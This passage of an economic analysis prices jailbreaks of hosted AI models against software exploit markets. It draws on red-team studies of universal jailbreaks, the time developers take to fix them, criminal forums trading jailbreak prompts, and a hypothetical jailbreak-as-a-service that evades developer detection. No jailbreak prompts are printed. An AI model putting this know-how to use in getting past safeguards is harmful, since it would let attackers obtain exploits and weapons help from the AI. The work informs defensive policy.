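The developer's policy can also reduce what a jailbreak adds. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. It is willing to let Fable 5 find flaws that those models could also find, since this helps defenders too, though in practice its filters block many such requests as a precaution. As open-weight models improve, Anthropic has less reason to refuse, and a jailbreak adds less.

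The gap could also widen. InternetUA, citing Reuters, says that in October China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and limiting tools that find flaws automatically. If such rules kept Chinese companies from publishing their best hacking models, jailbreaks of American models would be worth more.

These hacking results are weak evidence about other subjects. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, and OpenAI's $50,000 reward is for a jailbreak that gets help with biology. Open-weight models might be a much worse substitute in biology than in hacking, or a better one.

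### What a bug-finding jailbreak is worth

Hacking is the easiest use to put a price on, because researchers have measured what the substitute costs. If a buyer wants a jailbreak only as a way to get exploits, it is worth at most

number of exploits × (cost by the next best way − cost with the jailbreak)

The best measured cost comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The Epoch AI researchers had GLM-5.3 work from fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. The model built a working exploit for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit let a web page read files on a visitor's computer. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

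Anyone can therefore get such an exploit for about $1,000 without a jailbreak. Even if a jailbroken closed model did the same work for free, it would save the buyer only $1,000 per exploit, or $6,000 for the six versions. Firefox now releases an update every week, so a buyer who wanted an exploit for every version over a year would save at most 52 × $1,000 = $52,000.

The closed model is not free, so the saving is smaller. If it did the job for $600, the buyer would save $400 per exploit, or $20,800 a year. He might also save nothing. AISI found that, on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A paying customer who jailbroke Opus 4.6 for such work would therefore pay $9.05 more per task than with GLM-5.2. He might still prefer the closed model if it were faster, or if he were using a stolen account that somebody else paid for.

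The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment, or at least $16,700 per version. A beginner might pay a lot for a jailbroken model that needed less preparation, but they would still need somewhere to test their exploits, so the jailbreak would save them only part of the $100,000.

The same calculation can also give a very large value. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 trying to get GLM-5.3 to attack Chrome in the same way, and failed. If no open-weight model can do it, the best alternative to a jailbreak is to pay specialists or buy an exploit. Crowdfense offers up to $1.5 million for a full chain against Chrome on desktop. If a jailbroken model could build an equally good chain for $100,000, the jailbreak would save its owner up to $1.4 million on the first chain.

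That condition is demanding, and the V8 tests of Mythos Preview fell far short of it. The model started from flaws that Google had already fixed, and taking over V8 is like taking over one browser tab. Ament and colleagues also warn that their failure is weak evidence, since better prompts or a newer open-weight model might succeed. If an open-weight model succeeded for $200,000, the most the jailbreak could save would fall from $1.4 million to $100,000, even if the jailbreak and the number of Chrome users stayed the same.

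The best model made a clear difference on Windows. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft had just fixed. Mythos Preview built eight different exploits that turned limited access into full control, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 built none, although the researchers had turned off its safeguards, so a perfect jailbreak of it would have been worth nothing for this task.

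For Mythos Preview, a rough comparison is the $8,000 that a forum seller asked for this type of Windows exploit in 2023. At that price, eight exploits would have cost $64,000, so the model would have saved a buyer about $48,000. The exploits would also have lost much of their value quickly, because Microsoft's automatic update service typically gets a fix to 90 percent of a company's computers within a week.

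### Why cheaper bug-finding lowers the price of bugs

A buyer who wants exploits to sell also earns less from a jailbreak when others can make exploits as cheaply. Suppose an exploit sells for $100,000 and only he has a jailbreak that lets him make one for $2,000. He earns $98,000 on each sale. Once ten other people have the jailbreak, or an open-weight model can do the same work, competition pushes the price towards $2,000 and removes nearly all his profit.

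Defenders reduce an attacker's income further by using the same models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Once a flaw is fixed, an attacker can no longer sell it as a zero-day, and he has to expect the remaining ones to be fixed sooner. GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which released a fix on 27 October.

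The cost of finding flaws is also falling quickly. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a critical flaw in V8 that generally available models could not find in May. One found it for $43 in July, and one found it for $4 in September. Xint sells AI bug-finding and chose this single flaw itself, so the exact rate of decline means little. Another vendor, Semgrep, tested models on a common type of website flaw in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*. GLM-5.3 was about as accurate as Opus 4.8 and cost 15 cents for each real flaw it found, compared with $1.04 for Opus 4.8, so nobody would need to jailbreak Opus 4.8 to find flaws of this type.

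But a model's report of a possible flaw is a long way from something a broker would buy. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of a confirmed flaw as

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) / (number of reports × fraction that are real)

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports at $2 each, checking each one costs $50, and 2 percent are real. Finding the 20 real flaws costs $52,000, or $2,600 each. If a jailbreak made the reports free, each real flaw would still cost $2,500, a saving of only $100. A model that also did the checking, for example by building an exploit that demonstrably works, would save far more.

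Pesoli and colleagues don't expect the price of a full exploit chain to fall to the cost of running a model, because buyers also pay for reliability, secrecy and exclusive use, which take more work and are harder to copy. Prices are most likely to fall for simple exploits and for exploits of flaws that are already public, and attackers can already use an open-weight model for much of that work.

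## How long a jailbreak lasts, and whether it can be sold exclusively

The exploits RAND studied stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A jailbreak of a hosted model (one that runs only on its developer's computers) probably lasts weeks or months, though nobody seems to have published an average. If it lasts a month, a jailbreak that would earn its owner $1 million a year is worth about $80,000. Such a jailbreak is also hard to sell to just one buyer.

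### How a developer ends a jailbreak

When Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone, each owner still has to install the fix. Firewall customers also have to install updates, and the slow ones give the owner of an exploit about a month of extra use. The owner of a jailbreak gets no such extra time, because when a developer changes a hosted model, the change applies to everyone at the next request.

The developer can also inspect every use of a jailbreak, because each attempt passes through its own servers. An agency that breaks into a phone, by contrast, tries to leave nothing for Apple to find. Anthropic says some of Fable 5's safeguards work after the event, by analysing patterns of misuse. An attacker may therefore get an answer but lose the jailbreak within days.

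In an emergency the developer can switch the model off, whereas Apple could not switch off every iPhone. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, so anyone who knew Amazon's jailbreak had only those three days to use it.

Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI paid for jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 from April to July 2026, then limited its bounty to GPT-5.6. An attacker can keep using the older model as long as OpenAI offers it, but the model's advantage over open-weight models shrinks in the meantime.

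A well-defended model has several layers of protection, so a jailbreak, like an exploit chain, can fail when any one part stops working. Suppose a jailbreak has to get past both the model's training and a separate filter, and the developer changes each layer in a way that blocks the jailbreak once every 60 days on average. If the changes to the two layers are independent, the jailbreak lasts 30 days on average.

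Some jailbreaks last longer, though, because blocking one more technique usually means blocking more honest customers too. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A developer may decide that a jailbreak isn't worth fixing if it only unlocks requests within the safety margin, so a minor jailbreak could outlast a universal one.

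Some weaknesses may also be hard to fix no matter how much effort the developer puts in. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch.

### How long fixes have taken

RAND could track 127 zero-day exploits from the day they were discovered, but the evidence on how long jailbreaks last is limited to individual cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that outsiders cannot see how quickly developers respond to jailbreaks, and they want an independent clearing house to publish how long fixes take for each model.

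The best-documented fix is Anthropic's response to Amazon's report. The new filter was ready within 18 days of the government's order, though the fix may have taken more or less time counted from when Anthropic first saw the report. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that both were extremely strong.

The company had more reason to hurry than usual, because two models were off the market. The filter's success rate of over 99 percent also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to variations on it.

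A flaw in xAI's model Grok, a prompt injection that stole users' data, lasted longer. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that xAI learned of it in June and that it still worked in August, at least seven weeks later. A company would presumably fix such a flaw sooner than a jailbreak, since the victims are its own customers. No fix date has been published for the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI in October 2025.

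Anthropic says it will start to deploy countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. That could cut the time such a jailbreak lasts to days or hours. But this is still a promise, and it is for a class whose example, in Anthropic's description, is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

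These cases are too few and too unusual to average. The 30 days used below is an assumption, somewhere between the Anthropic and Grok cases.

### How hard it is to find another

A buyer whose jailbreak has stopped working will want to know what a new one costs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has the best figures on the expert time needed to find one. AISI's testers worked with leading AI companies, posed as attackers, and found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

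AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert broke one in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the other required a new jailbreak and took over seven hours, about 40 times as much work.

Seven hours is still only a working day, while RAND's median exploit took 22 days. At $200 an hour, a generous rate chosen for illustration, seven hours of work costs $1,400. The comparison slightly overstates an attacker's speed, because AISI's testers are specialists and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. But biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI often found it much easier to get models to help with other things.

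A seller also can't count on jailbreaks becoming scarce as models improve. AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The amount of work the developer had put into the model's defences mattered more.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) later reported the cost of the search in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tested four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation. They made 1,000 attacks by combining known components at random, and another 500 using combinations that experts chose. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five subjects, which covered hacking and several kinds of weapon.

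| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The last column assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement of the results, warns that the figures measure difficulty, not market prices. But they still limit the market price, because a buyer with similar tools would not pay $1,000 for a Grok 4.5 jailbreak he could find for $58, even if he expected to earn $1 million from it.

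Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful, so the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show that those models are safe from all attackers. By early August, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, someone had found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of RAND's yearly rediscovery rate for exploits, and one would be hard to define. FAR.AI's components allow more than 100 million combinations, so two people who search separately are unlikely to arrive at the same text. But if one of them reports a jailbreak similar to the other's, and the developer trains a filter against the whole class, both stop working. 0DIN pays less for repeat reports, which suggests that it expects some duplicates but doesn't show how many it gets.

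### Old weaknesses in new models

The method behind a jailbreak can last much longer than its text. Timm and colleagues took most of their components from public sources and rewrote them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact versions in circulation. They think the method still works when the text is new. This is an expert judgement, since they did not compare the old texts with the new ones, but the rewritten attacks worked hundreds of times.

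They also tested Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. The expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks in this test either. The developer's record is probably a better guide to how long a jailbreak will last than the model's version number.

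*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts across a set of models. Only 151 prompts, or 4.7 percent, worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and another 215 almost never worked on any. For the rest, success depended on the model, and even models with the same training can have different weaknesses.

A jailbreak that worked reliably on one model was more likely to work reliably on another if both were built from the same base model, which is what the first and longest stage of training produces. Transfer between models fell most when their base models differed, and different training data in the later stages lowered it by a further 2.2 percentage points. A jailbreak is therefore more likely to keep working when a developer updates only the later stages than when it starts again from a new base model.

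None of these studies tracked specific jailbreaks across releases of a commercial model and recorded when each one stopped working, which is the measurement a buyer would want most.

### What the jailbreak is worth

The lifetime formula used for exploits, v / (r + d), needs only a different death rate d. A mean life of 30 days gives d = 365 / 30 = 12.17. With a benefit of $1 million a year and a discount rate of 0.10, the jailbreak is worth

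$1,000,000 / (0.10 + 12.17) ≈ $82,000

The last column of the table uses the formula in reverse to show the yearly benefit needed for a value of $1 million.

| Mean life | Value at $1 million a year | Yearly benefit needed for a value of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $8,200 | $122 million |
| 18 days | $49,000 | $20 million |
| 30 days | $82,000 | $12 million |
| 90 days | $241,000 | $4.2 million |
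| 1 year | $909,000 | $1.1 million |
| 6.9 years (RAND's exploits) | $4.1 million | $245,000 |

At $1 million a year, a jailbreak would have to last about 13 months to be worth $1 million. OpenAI kept neither of two successive models as the lead model in its bounty programme for that long, so the jailbreak would almost certainly have to keep working after a change of model.

The other formula, w / k, accounts for the risk that using a jailbreak exposes it. If each use is worth $50,000 (w) and has a 20 percent chance of ending the jailbreak (k), the owner can expect five uses, worth at most $250,000 in total. To reach $1 million, the owner would have to cut the risk to 5 percent or find uses worth $200,000 each.

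A jailbreak counts as exposed here only if the developer notices it and fixes the weakness. Every use sends the text to the developer's servers, but that alone doesn't harm the jailbreak's owner. If the developer notices 40 percent of uses and fixes half of what it notices, then k, the chance that a given use exposes the jailbreak, is 20 percent. If the developer bans the account without fixing the weakness, the attacker only needs a new account.

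The two limits work together, which makes high values harder to reach than either formula suggests. Suppose the owner uses the jailbreak 20 times a year at $50,000 a time, for a total of $1 million. With k at 20 percent, his own use adds 20 × 0.20 = 4 to the yearly death rate. If other causes would end the jailbreak in 30 days on average, it is worth

$1,000,000 / (0.10 + 12.17 + 4) ≈ $61,000

If the risk of exposure falls to 5 percent, the value rises only to $75,000, because the jailbreak usually stops working for some other reason first. With a mean life of two years and a 1 percent risk, the value is $1.25 million. Some exploits meet those conditions, but no published evidence shows that a jailbreak of a well-defended hosted model does.

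Unreliable jailbreaks are worth even less, since failed attempts can also expose them. If a jailbreak succeeds one time in four and each attempt carries a 5 percent risk of exposure, the owner can expect 20 attempts and five successes. If each success is worth $50,000, the jailbreak is worth at most $250,000. One that always worked would be worth up to $1 million at the same risk.

A short life hardly matters to a buyer who wants a single piece of work from a model, because he has no use for the jailbreak once the work is done. A spy agency, by contrast, needs an exploit to keep working so that it can read next month's messages as well as today's. If the work the buyer wants from the model is worth $1 million more to him than anything he could get elsewhere, the jailbreak is worth $1 million to him, even if the developer fixes it the next morning. A chain of exploits against Chrome could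 be such a job, though no model in the tests described earlier came close to building one.

A big job takes many requests, however. If it needs 100, and each has a 1 percent chance of ending the jailbreak, the buyer has a 37 percent chance of finishing. If the finished job is worth $1 million to him, the jailbreak is worth at most about $370,000.

### Trouble with an exclusive sale

Sellers of software exploits charge extra for exclusive rights, but the seller of a jailbreak would find it harder to do so. Suppose a jailbreak works for 30 days on average, and a second owner doubles the rate at which it is likely to stop working. Sharing it then cuts its average life to 15 days, so exclusivity accounts for about $41,000 of the value of the $82,000 jailbreak. But the buyer has little reason to believe that the seller won't also sell it to someone else.

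Many jailbreaks are short texts that anyone can copy into a message. The June 2026 *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, a security company, describes criminal forums and channels where people discuss and offer them. One forum user said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through the messaging service Telegram. Another claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release, and posted the complete file with instructions. ZeroFox didn't confirm that it worked, and three weeks later Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. Even so, anyone selling a jailbreak exclusively has to compete with people who give similar ones away.

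Arrow's paradox is also worse for jailbreaks. A broker who buys an iPhone exploit can test it on his own phones without connecting to Apple. To test a jailbreak of a hosted model, he has to send it to the developer. If each use has a 20 percent chance of ruining the jailbreak, three tests have a 49 percent chance of doing so. Even at 1 percent per use, 50 tests have a 39 percent chance.

Testing a jailbreak takes a fair number of attempts because the results vary. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each of its prompts. Most prompts gave consistent results, but for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible (complete failure) to the highest (complete success).

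Suppose the seller promises that a jailbreak works 80 percent of the time, and the buyer sees six successes in ten tests. Even if the promise is true, six or fewer successes would occur about 12 percent of the time, so the buyer can't tell whether he was unlucky or the seller lied. A hundred tests would settle it, but they would also give the developer more chances to notice the jailbreak. Software exploits can be unreliable too, but a buyer can test them in private as often as he likes.

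Success rates against new models are low. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that an attack gets help with chemical weapons in a single attempt. In November 2026 it was 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries for an even chance of success against the Google model and 50 against OpenAI's. These rates cover a collection of attacks, and a seller would offer the best one, so they indicate how hard the models are to jailbreak rather than how well a purchased jailbreak would work.

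A broker may be able to test a jailbreak privately first, using a stand-in model on his own computers. A guest on a CyberScoop podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, described finding jailbreaks on small open-weight models that then worked on leading commercial systems. But jailbreaks are less likely to carry over when the base model is different, so success on the stand-in would only suggest that the jailbreak works on the real model, and the buyer would still want to see it work there.

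The usual contract terms don't solve the problem either. Netragard's clients paid for cheaper exploits in one sum after a month. A jailbreak with a mean life of 30 days has a 37 percent chance of still working by then. Those terms would put most of the risk on the seller, who would want a much higher price or payment in advance. Buyers would have even better reasons to refuse such demands than they do with exploits.

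If the jailbreak later turns up elsewhere, the seller can claim that someone else discovered it independently, as sellers of exploits do. The developer may also have found it in its own records, and a buyer who used it carelessly can't rule out that he exposed it himself.

The jailbreaks that worry developers most would be among the hardest to sell exclusively. Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on the first or second try and needs little skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system in November that also considers ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). Buyers like ease of use too, but a jailbreak that anyone can use from a single message is also easy for anyone to pass on.

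### Selling the answers

Some attacks are more than a fixed text and may take many steps, need constant adjustment, or rely on software that searches for a new jailbreak when the old one fails. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A customer who sees only one jailbreak generated this way can copy it but can't generate new ones.

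The owner of a system like this could keep it and sell access. A customer would send a request and receive the model's answer, much as NSO's customers chose a phone and received its messages. This avoids Arrow's paradox, because the customer can judge a few sample answers without seeing how the seller got them. The seller, rather than the customer, would also bear the risk of a fix and have to supply a replacement.

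The method can be worth far more than any jailbreak it produces. Suppose each jailbreak lasts 30 days and a new one costs $14,000, the amount below which FAR.AI would not expect to find one for the strongest models. Replacements then cost about $170,000 a year. If continuous access is worth $1 million a year, the owner clears $830,000. If the method itself lasts two years on average, its death rate is 0.5, and it is worth

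$830,000 / (0.10 + 0.50) ≈ $1.4 million

With a mean life of one year, it is worth about $750,000. The $14,000 is a lower bound, so replacements could cost much more. At $82,000 each, they would use up the whole benefit. Still, this is the most plausible route to a price in the millions, and it resembles how spyware companies make money from exploits.

A service that runs customers' requests for them has its own weaknesses. All the requests go through the same developer, who will detect a busy service sooner than a single careful user. An automated search can also involve many failed attempts, which the developer may notice before the search succeeds. Customers have to tell the seller what they want. A criminal may not mind this, but a spy agency would be reluctant to show a broker its questions.

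### Models that nobody can fix

A jailbreak of an open-weight model could work for as long as anyone runs a downloaded copy because, as AISI points out, a developer can't patch the weaknesses of a model it no longer hosts.

With a death rate of zero, the formula gives $10 million, but nobody would pay anything like that. According to AISI, simple methods can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and the owner can turn off any separate filters. If this costs him $500, a made-up figure, he would pay at most $500 for a jailbreak, however long it lasts. The $1 million a year comes from having the model, which he already does.

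A jailbreak of an open-weight model might still be worth a little to someone who uses the model through a company that hosts it and adds filters. That customer can't alter the hosted model, but he can usually download his own copy or switch to a less careful host. The jailbreak could be worth more if it also worked on a commercial model, but then the buyer would be paying for access to the commercial model, and that model's developer could fix the flaw.

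Some developers try to protect open-weight models by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on biological models in October 2026 and found that it worked, though further training might undo it. A jailbreak cannot defeat this defence, because it can only draw out what the model has learned. A buyer who wanted the missing ability would have to pay for data and training, or use a different model.
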